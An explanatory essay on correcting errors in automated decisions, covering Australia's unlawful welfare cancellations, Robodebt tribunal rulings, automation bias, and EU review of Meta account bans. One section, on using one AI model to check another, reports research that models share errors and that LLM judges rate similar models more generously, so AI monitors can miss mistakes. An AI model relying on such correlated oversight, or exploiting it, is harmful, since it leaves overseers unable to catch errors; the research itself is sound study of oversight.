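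The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found this process neither fair nor reasonable. In its first letter, DEWR did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. Some people had to reconstruct their circumstances from three years earlier, although the agencies had caused the problem. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim, and nobody had made one by December.

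Officials had not considered at the time whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances, so they had little reason to write down the relevant facts missing from the records. A review based mainly on those records was bound to leave many cases undecided. The 307 people who did not reply may have had no case, but they may also have moved or thrown away the documents.

### The larger estimate and the restart in 2026

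A separate fault may have affected far more people. Job seekers whose payments are on hold have four weeks to reconnect with employment services before they risk cancellation. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to a system change in December 2020, after which the software calculated the deadline from the wrong dates. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, people had two days less than they should have. DEWR staff discovered the problem in September 2024 while making other changes, and the department paused these cancellations too.

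Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled unlawfully between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The group's chief executive, Kate Allingham, described the figure as its own analysis. The ombudsman's figure of 964 people covers only the cancellations that ignored the new discretion.

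DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* argues that many of the people who missed the four-week deadline may have lost nothing. In earlier departmental data, a large majority of people who did not get back in touch reported having a job three months later. This is a good reason to think fewer than 310,000 people lost money they needed, but it does not make the cancellations lawful, and it does not apply to people who were still out of work.

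In December 2025 the government set aside money for compensation and for human decision-makers. Simon Duggan, DEWR's secretary, later told a Senate committee that the repair was taking so long because it needed "more substantive changes to IT systems, procedures and training" (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*). On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations for missing the four-week deadline and suspensions for refusing work. ACOSS, Economic Justice Australia and three other groups opposed the restart. In a joint statement, they complained that DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the framework was lawful (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*).

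The cancellations that began the affair are still on hold. Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once officials are in place to exercise the discretion. The 2022 law also required DEWR to adopt safeguards for digital services, called the Digital Protections Framework, which is still a draft more than four years later. DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, so they still have to apply for it.

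### Do people defer to software?

Officials who can overrule a program may still go along with it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer that warned them of problems. They noticed 59% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while students without the computer noticed 97% of those problems. Some students with the computer also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

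Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists did not rate the scans without a suggestion, so the gap between each pair of figures combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

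Evidence from government is less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them warier than usual.

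These results are compatible, because the Dutch experiments compared two sources of advice, while the flying experiment compared having an automated aid with having none. People may defer about equally to a program and to a colleague. If so, replacing the program with a human adviser would not solve the problem, since the reviewer would still start from someone else's answer. Having reviewers record their own view of the evidence before they see the original decision might help more, though none of these experiments tested that.

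Australia's program gave officials no decision to make about cancellations, so deference to the software explains little about the unlawful ones. The human decision-makers planned for 2027 will need a real choice and enough information about each person to make it. Otherwise, they may approve whatever the software would have done.

### When one AI reviews another

An agency could also use one AI model to check another's decisions. Language models can read a long file in seconds, so an agency could review every refusal, including those nobody has appealed. How much this would help depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

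*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

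The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a reviewing model will miss a mistake. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewing model is also wrong about 10% of claims. If its errors are independent, it will miss about ten of the 100 mistakes. If the two models tend to get the same claims wrong, it might miss 60. An agency that tested the reviewer only on a general sample of claims would find an error rate of about 10% in either case.

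A model may also be too generous to answers that resemble its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them. The study also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, but this trend gives no reason to expect the newer models' errors to be more independent.

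Even two models with unrelated weaknesses would make the same error if the agency gave them the same faulty instructions. If DEWR had asked an AI to check cancellations against its business rules, the AI would have had good reason to approve all 985. Asking it to compare the business rules with the amended Act would have been a much better test.

Reviews of a system can also contain mistakes. DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the framework's software, and in 2025 Deloitte reported that the system's logic did not match the law. After the press questioned the report's citations, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and DEWR published a corrected version. Senators discussed the use of AI in the report at a hearing that October, according to a summary of the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26*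 (2025). DEWR did not explain in its statement what caused the errors, and it continued to act on the report's recommendations.

### What internal review does catch

Internal review works best when the error concerns one person's circumstances and new evidence can show it. When a provider reported that someone in the Penalty Zone had failed to meet a requirement, a Services Australia official investigated and spoke to the person. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials investigated 18,170 of these reports and rejected 27%, or about 4,900, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. But the same officials, using the same software, failed to apply the new discretion.

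The conversations gave officials facts about individual cases, as the reasons for the rejections, recorded from July 2022, show. Medical conditions accounted for 21%, and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong place or time, for another 21%. A major personal crisis explained 10%. In 7% there had been no failure, sometimes because the person had attended on time or had never received proper notice. A job seeker can tell an official about an illness or a missed letter, but is unlikely to know that the software is out of date with the law.

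New information also mattered when officials assessed whether people could meet their requirements. In the three months from July 2024, officials did 3,820 of these assessments and found that 51% of the people could not. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. A draft of the ombudsman's report described these results as overturned decisions. Services Australia objected that the assessments test whether someone can meet the requirements, not whether the provider was right to set them. The objection is fair, but the figures still show how much was missing from the providers' records.

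This kind of review favours people who can explain themselves. In the examples the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, the result depended most on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to share personal details with a stranger. Providers' notes often had too little detail to help people who could not speak up. Officials could also investigate only what reached them. Services Australia does not review demerits, so a person who disputes one must go back to the provider that recorded it, or to DEWR.

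The letters did not make decisions easier to challenge. Services Australia's standard cancellation letter gave only one reason, that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. The right to a review was in small print at the end. The letter was labelled a notice of a decision under social security law, with no explanation that this meant the person could challenge it at a tribunal. In one of four recorded investigations, the official failed to offer a review of the penalty. In February 2025, seven months after DEWR had paused these cancellations, Services Australia was still warning people that another failure could lead to one.

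The system automatically suspends payments to people in the Penalty Zone as soon as it registers a failure, while other job seekers have five working days to give a reason or meet the requirement. Officials rejected more than a quarter of the reported failures they investigated, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that many people had probably lost access to their money without good cause. He recommended giving everyone the five days. Services Australia declined, saying the decision belonged to DEWR. DEWR accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department" in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

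A suspended payment usually resumes once the person does what the provider asks, so someone with rent due has a strong reason to comply quickly, even if the provider was wrong. Providers suspended payments about 1.37 million times in 2023–24, so the 18,170 investigations over more than two years covered very few of the failures that led to suspensions. Job seekers can ask Services Australia to review a suspension, but DEWR could not tell the ombudsman how many provider decisions people had challenged.

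## Why a successful appeal can leave the system unchanged

Tribunals can catch errors that internal reviewers miss because they do not rely on the agency's manuals or software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, they caught such errors hundreds of times. The government largely accepted those rulings, but only for the people who had appealed, and kept using the same method to raise debts against everyone else.

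According to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In that time, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### How averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, calculated the debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, but the law based benefits on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

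Ben, an invented warehouse worker, earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and earned nothing. He claimed a benefit of A$600 a fortnight only while out of work, and truthfully reported no earnings. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
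| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although Ben owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary, as the social security researcher Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

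In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary, according to passages Beach quotes from the later royal commission.

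### Rulings that other claimants could not read

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the first tier held hearings in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. At the second tier, both sides had to attend, and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

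On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He told DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain itself. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

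Other members reached similar conclusions. In 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging or refused to accept the debts it produced. In another 114, members accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that they had not considered the relevant law. About four in five of these decisions went against the government, but there was only about one such ruling for every 1,000 people with a debt.

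DHS did not appeal against Carney's rulings. One of its lawyers reviewed the March decision and found no error of law, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). But DHS kept averaging other people's incomes, on the grounds that tribunal members did not all agree. It also did not tell members about the earlier rulings when they heard later cases. The commission held that this breached the government's duty to act as a "model litigant", which includes helping a tribunal reach the right decision.

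Someone who received a debt notice in 2018 therefore could not easily learn that the tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method behind it. Even inside DHS, knowledge of the rulings was patchy. Elizabeth Bundy, who had run its internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

### The Ombudsman's investigation and the press

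By early 2017, journalists, academics, welfare groups and some politicians were attacking the scheme as unfair. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation on its own initiative that January and reported later that year. The royal commission thought effective scrutiny at this point might have made the scheme untenable.

The ombudsman's report did not examine whether averaging was lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the commission's findings, the office did not get legal advice on the question, left draft text about legality out of the report and dealt inadequately with the accuracy of the debts. DHS gave the office incomplete and inconsistent information, but the office did not use its power to compel answers. DHS officials treated the report's contents as negotiable, and the commission found no evidence that anyone at the office had corrected them. The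 commission also found that officials had deceived the ombudsman.

The ombudsman's office apparently did not know about the tribunal's unpublished rulings against averaging, so the lack of publication had weakened a second check on the system. But by mid-2017 the barrister Peter Hanks had set out the legal objection in a public paper, so the office could have found that objection without seeing the rulings. The commission concluded that in almost three years of investigating complaints about Robodebt, the office had failed to expose the maladministration.

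Press coverage did not stop the scheme either. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded with a media strategy that included using information about benefit recipients. The royal commission found that this use of their information discouraged criticism and called it an abuse of power. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the outcry began, which is evidence that outside pressure does not reliably succeed where appeals fail.

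Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his appointment. The commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. After leaving, he was free to speak publicly, and in 2018 he published an article arguing that averaging was unjust and unlawful. The Canberra Times reports that the article and another tribunal ruling led DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

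### The Amato case and the refunds

In 2019 the state-funded legal service Victoria Legal Aid challenged two people's debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, the government reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. The government also gave up almost all of its claim against Deanna Amato and returned the tax refund it had taken from her, but her case continued because she claimed interest on that money. In November the government conceded, and the court declared by consent that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt.

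The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Lawyers also filed a class action on 19 November. According to a timeline in The Conversation, the government agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and add A$112 million in interest. This corrected the system on a very large scale, because the refunds went to people who had never appealed as well as to those who had.

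When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, it observed that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing and letting a court settle the law. DHS and DSS had done neither. It was reasonable for DHS not to appeal if its lawyers thought Carney was right, but then it had no good reason to continue the scheme.

### Compensation in 2026

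The government that took office in 2022 set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which reported the following July. Its hearings uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which here meant that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024, two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. The parties agreed on new terms in 2025, so no court ruled on the claim.

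Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, and an individual assessment, which may pay more but requires evidence of loss. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

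Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's first ruling.

Even after the courts had stepped in, part of the remedy again depended on people coming forward, because they had to register for this money. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 did. That is at most 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. One objector to the settlement pointed out that the first settlement had not required registration, and argued that vulnerable people might not realise they now had to act.

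### Conceding single cases to protect the rule

The American law professor Marc Galanter offered a general explanation for this pattern in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court rarely, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which handle many similar cases. One-shotters mostly care about winning their own case, while repeat players also care about the rules courts will apply to future cases. Repeat players can therefore settle or concede cases likely to produce an unfavourable ruling and fight those likely to produce a favourable one. Over time, the published law may come to favour them, even if every judge is impartial.

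Robodebt shows how little money an agency can lose by conceding individual cases. The average debt was about A$4,070. If DHS had given up that amount in each of the 431 cases, it would have lost roughly A$1.75 million, a thousandth of what it was claiming overall. An appeal with a 1% chance of ending the whole scheme would have carried an expected loss of about A$17.6 million, ten times as much.

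Claimants could not easily obtain a more authoritative ruling. A person who wins at the first tier has no reason to appeal and usually no right to a ruling on anyone else's debt. Only the department has a reason to appeal, so it can prevent such a ruling by accepting the loss.

There is some evidence that officials understood this. In May 2018 the tribunal made another decision against averaging, and DSS discontinued an appeal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, an internal legal note had pointed out that the appeal would expose the question of illegality and undermine the "whole approach" of that phase of the scheme. Carney told the royal commission that DHS normally "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

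The government said it did not appeal the rulings because it wanted to spare claimants another hearing. The royal commission was sceptical, and added that even a genuine concern for claimants had to be weighed against the question of whether the whole programme was legal. Another possible defence is that government lawyers should not bring hopeless appeals. That would justify accepting the rulings, but not ignoring them in other cases.

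### Known mistakes that nobody has to correct

In many organisations, people leave a known mistake in place because correcting it is nobody's job, not for strategic reasons. Freilich and Price, in *Uncorrected* (2026), describe this problem in the information that American legal institutions produce, such as maps, patents and criminal records. They argue that errors often remain even when everyone involved accepts that they are errors.

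In one example, an FBI record wrongly stated that a man had said on the radio that he was a communist, and he was denied a security clearance. A trial court agreed that the record was wrong and ordered the FBI to remove the information. An appeals court reversed that order because the law did not require the FBI to correct some of its records. The federal government's flood maps are another example. Congress accepted that they contained many errors and required the responsible agency to update them every five years, but the agency has done less than half of this work on schedule.

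Freilich and Price distinguish mistakes in information from wrong outcomes, and Robodebt involved both. Two of the causes they identify fit it well. The first is poor communication between institutions: DHS handled most of the tribunal cases and DSS was responsible for the law, but neither had a system for studying the rulings and sharing what it learned. The second is too much reliance on self-interest. The legal system depends on people to pursue errors that harm them, but someone whose debt is gone has little reason to keep challenging the method that produced it.

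This explanation and Galanter's require different remedies. Better reporting might be enough if officials do not know about a ruling. But if they know and prefer to keep it quiet, better reporting will only help them do so, unless someone outside the department also sees the reports or officials have a duty to act on them.

### What the Ombudsman found at four agencies

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined whether agencies were learning from tribunal cases. In Australia, merits review means that a tribunal makes a fresh decision on the facts and the law. The investigation covered four agencies that accounted for about 96% of the tribunal's new cases.

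| Agency | What it decides | What it did with tribunal results |
|---|---|---|
| Comcare | Workers' compensation | Discussed the wider implications of each decision and recorded lessons |
| National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) | Disability support | Reported adverse decisions to senior executives and studied trends |
| Services Australia | Social security | Checked each decision for systemic implications, but had no agency-wide goals for learning |
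| Department of Home Affairs | Visas and citizenship | Analysed decisions well in some branches, but had no agency-wide system |

All four agencies generally had suitable procedures for handling individual cases, but they were weaker at using the results to improve later decisions. Only Comcare consistently tracked and reported all the basic measures the ombudsman looked for, including how often the tribunal overturned its decisions, how often cases settled and how long they took. Staff at all four agencies said they rarely started test cases, which can settle an uncertain point of law.

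The largest gap was in cases that ended before a hearing. About 75% of Comcare's tribunal cases settled, as did 74% of the NDIA's cases about support plans and up to 81% of social security cases at the second tier. None of the agencies systematically studied why. Some people had come to believe they could get certain kinds of disability support only by appealing. If they were right, the NDIA was correcting its decisions only for those who appealed. But settlements can also have innocent causes. The NDIA said applicants often supplied new evidence once their appeal had begun, and Services Australia said its staff gave people fuller explanations at that stage.

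Comcare's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Its open cases fell from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in June 2023, which Comcare attributed to its litigation strategy. Better original decisions would reduce open cases, but so would quicker settlements. Another target was the share of tribunal cases with a successful outcome, but an agency can raise that share by conceding the cases it expects to lose.

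The investigation relied on the agencies' documents and 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff. The investigators did not interview people who had appealed or check their cases. Their findings are therefore good evidence about procedures, but they cannot show whether Comcare's better procedures led to fewer wrong decisions.

### Do single rulings turn on their facts?

Accused of neglecting tribunal rulings, the agencies replied that many rulings "turn on their own facts" and that tribunal members sometimes disagree, so appealing against each unfavourable decision would waste money. The NDIA added that disability plans contain many separate supports, and that cases that look alike may differ in important ways. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that this was true of most of the NDIA's cases.

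One can test the reply by asking whether the ruling's reasoning would also apply to someone else. Suppose a tribunal finds that a woman with a particular back injury needs a more expensive wheelchair. The agency may learn little from that ruling about the next applicant. But Carney ruled that an annual total cannot show what a person earned in a given fortnight. That reasoning applied to Ben and to everyone else whose debt was based on averaging alone, whatever their job or circumstances.

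A better argument for the government is that tribunal members disagreed. With 431 decisions on one side and 114 on the other, DHS could say that the law was unsettled. But that was a reason to seek a binding ruling, which the two departments avoided. DHS also had its own lawyer's view that Carney had made no error of law.

Even rulings that depend on the facts of each case can reveal a common fault. If 50 people win because they produced the same kind of medical report on appeal, the agency's original letter may not have asked for it clearly. No single case would prove this, and lawyers who look only for important points of law would probably miss it. To find the fault, an agency would have to group its successful cases, including those it settled, by the reason they succeeded.

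### Changes since the Royal Commission

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It must publish any decision that its president believes involves a significant conclusion of law or has major implications for government policy or administration. It can compel agencies to take part in hearings and can tell ministers about systemic problems. A new appeals panel can issue guidance that most tribunal members must take into account. These changes would have made it much harder to keep rulings like Carney's hidden.

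All four agencies accepted the ombudsman's recommendations. Services Australia's *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* (2026) commits the agency to a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes. That commitment does not cover settlements, though the agency told the ombudsman in 2024 that it would run a trial to track them. The Department of Social Services has promised to review tribunal decisions regularly and to work with Services Australia on what it learns from them. Neither agency's statement includes a promise to look for other people affected by the same mistake and repay them.

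A dispute over another way of calculating debts soon tested the new approach. For years the government had used "income apportionment" to divide earnings between fortnights when a payslip covered more than one. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating the affected debts. In October DSS announced that it would follow its own reading of the law, according to a postscript by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. This time DSS stated its disagreement publicly, and the benefit recipient in the case appealed. The Federal Court (Thawley, Hespe and Kennett, 2025) gave judgment in July 2025, less than 11 months after the tribunal's ruling. This open dispute reached a court far sooner than the one over Robodebt, but the recipient still had to appeal.

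Carney concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms as a whole protect individual rights better and show some promise, still untested, for dealing with systemic harm, but do little about its deeper causes. They also depend heavily on someone appealing. The unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework came to light through legal advice, not a tribunal ruling.

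### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An agency that does study its appeals still can't infer its overall error rate from the overturn rate alone. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions, people appeal 2,000 of them, and reviewers who are always right overturn 1,000. The overturn rate is 50%, but the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, depending on how many of the 98,000 decisions that nobody appealed were wrong.

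The appeals establish that 1,000 decisions were wrong and 1,000 were right. Nobody has checked the other 98,000. If they were all right, only 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions were wrong, or 1%. If they were all wrong, the total is 99,000, or 99%. In general:

lowest possible error rate = overturned decisions ÷ all decisions

highest possible error rate = (overturned decisions + decisions nobody appealed) ÷ all decisions

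More appeals only slowly narrow the range of possible error rates. With 20,000 appeals and 10,000 overturned decisions, the error rate could still be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A random audit could narrow that range much faster.

Both sides in a public argument can misuse these figures. A critic who says that half of the agency's decisions are wrong is treating people who appeal as typical. If the agency replies that reviewers have overturned only 1% of its decisions, it is counting every unchallenged decision as correct. In Robodebt, the agency's reasoning would have suggested that about one debt in 1,000 was faulty, when all of those based only on averaging were unlawful. People with unlawful debts could still owe money, and the 2026 settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had taken.

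Settlements make the overturn rate even less reliable. Suppose the agency in the example settles 900 of the 1,000 cases it would have lost. Reviewers now decide 1,100 cases and overturn 100, so the overturn rate falls from 50% to 9%, although the agency's original decisions are no better.

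## Independent review of account bans on social media

In the Robodebt cases, the tribunal could examine a debt and set it aside. The independent bodies that review social media bans in the European Union usually cannot see the evidence for a ban and have no power to restore an account, so a user can win the case and still be banned.

### The bans of 2025

In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, admitted that a "technical error" was wrongly suspending some Facebook Groups. It denied any wider problem, but more than 500 people told the BBC about lost accounts, and over 36,000 signed a petition accusing Meta of banning people by mistake. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta had often accused these users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

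People who appealed could not tell whether anyone had read their case. The BBC's *'There is a problem'* reports that Sam Tall, a 21-year-old from Bournemouth, had his appeal rejected after two minutes and concluded that software had decided it. Meta has said it moderates with both people and technology, but it did not comment on claims that AI was handling the appeals.

Some accounts returned soon after the BBC asked Meta's press office about them. Others returned without any reported press contact.

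| User | Meta's stated reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle DeMelo, Canada | Breaking a Meta policy | Accounts back a day after the BBC contacted Meta |
| "Lucia", Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Account back about seven hours after the BBC raised the case |
| Yassmine Boussihmed, Netherlands | Account integrity | Accounts back after the BBC sent questions, but Meta suspended her personal one again five minutes later |
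| Duncan Edmonstone, England | Cybersecurity | Account back after 12 days |
| Brittany Watson, Canada | Account integrity | Account back after nine days |

In May 2025, Instagram banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC called Ryan, under its child exploitation policy. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and found against him. In late July, Instagram restored the account and apologised for its mistake. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, Instagram banned him again and Facebook banned him for the first time. Facebook restored his account two days later, but Instagram did not. Meta gave the BBC no explanation.

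### Why the restored accounts are not a fair sample

Meta "frequently" lifted bans when the BBC raised them, but this is weak evidence of how many of its bans are wrong. People who know they have done nothing wrong are more likely to write to a broadcaster, and journalists are more likely to take up cases they find convincing.

Suppose Meta bans a million accounts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Five hundred people write to a journalist, who raises the 20 strongest cases, and Meta restores 15 of the accounts. Three-quarters of the cases in the news were then reversed, although only 1% of all the bans were wrong. The journalist could have got the same result if 20% of the bans had been wrong.

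A restoration does not prove that a ban was mistaken, since a company may give an account back to end an embarrassing story. It also does not prove that the journalist caused the reversal. Watson, Edmonstone and, the first time, Ryan all got their accounts back without any reported press contact, so some of the others might have recovered theirs without it too. In Lucia's case, a coincidence is unlikely because the gap was only seven hours. Her case suggests that Meta could reconsider a ban within a day once the right people looked at it, and that her ordinary appeal had not reached those people.

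### What EU law offers a banned user

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which came fully into force in February 2024, gives users two ways to challenge a ban without going to court. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the ban, the platform must reverse the ban "without undue delay". It must give reasons for its decision and tell the user about other ways to seek redress. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Software can still do most of the reviewing, because the Article does not specify how closely staff must supervise it.

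Article 21 of the Digital Services Act adds independent review by a private dispute body, which the user chooses from those a national regulator has certified for that kind of dispute. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, and a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU. The body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

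The user pays little or nothing for out-of-court dispute resolution. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith, according to *Out-of-court dispute resolution bodies* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

Both sides must engage with the dispute settlement body in good faith, and the platform may refuse only if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. But according to the text reproduced by Prighter, the body cannot impose a settlement, so the user has to go to court if the platform rejects the ruling. Article 21 therefore meets only half of the test for a built-in stage, because users can start a review by right but the platform decides whether to comply.

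### Winning by default

The fullest figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit dispute body in Dublin. When it receives an eligible dispute, it asks the platform for the relevant content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. This is a procedural ruling, so the Centre has not decided whether the platform was wrong.

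Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 on account bans and on posts that platforms had removed or refused to remove, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Overturned after the Centre saw the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after the Centre saw the content | 1,193 | 12% |

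The Centre began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, of which over 5,000 were eligible. It had seen the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of the eligible disputes, or under 3%. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those decisions, or about 50 accounts. Meta had supplied content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

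When a platform sends nothing and the user wins by default, the user gains little. The Centre cannot point to a harmless post that the company misread, so the company has no new reason to reverse the ban, and it has no duty to obey the decision. A defendant who ignores a claim in an ordinary civil court can lose and have to pay, but under Article 21 the platform may owe only a fee and can keep the account closed. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

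Default decisions also distort the overturn rate. In its *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the period to August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe reported overturning more than 90% of the account suspensions it decided. In many of those cases, the platform had not supplied the content. The later figure of 35% counts only disputes in which the Centre saw the content.

Even 35% may not apply to the other disputes. Platforms may find it easiest to supply evidence when one plainly offensive post caused the ban, and those bans are more likely to be right. In one such case, TikTok sent the Centre a post praising someone for throwing a brick into a flat, and the Centre upheld the ban. If the remaining bans rest on weaker evidence, more than 35% of them may be wrong. The share could also be lower, because platforms may be unable to find material for spam accounts that they were right to close.

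The process can work when platforms send the evidence. A Romanian user challenged a TikTok ban for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok sent the video, the Centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok restored the account. But platforms often ignore even rulings based on evidence. Three campaign groups obtained more than 1,000 such rulings on posts that platforms had left up. Most were in the groups' favour, but the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out.

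The Centre has some interest in these figures. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, and it charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides, so it earns more when it decides more disputes. The fees are meant to cover its costs, and they give it no obvious reason to misreport how often platforms send it content.

Appeals Centre Europe's newest figures are only slightly more encouraging for banned users. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, half of which overlaps with the earlier report. The Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59%. Scams had become the most common subject, so the rise may reflect a different mix of cases. Meta had become somewhat better at sharing content from suspended accounts, but the Centre says getting this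 content is still a problem on all platforms. Google supplied two of the more than 850 pieces of content the Centre requested.

Dispute bodies could also help correct the systems behind wrong decisions. The Centre's decisions settle individual disputes and do not comment on policy, but it passes examples of recurring failures to EU regulators. It has done this for hate speech, where it has seen more than 1,400 reported posts. It has far less to report about account bans because it has seen the content behind so few of them.

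### Accusations of child abuse

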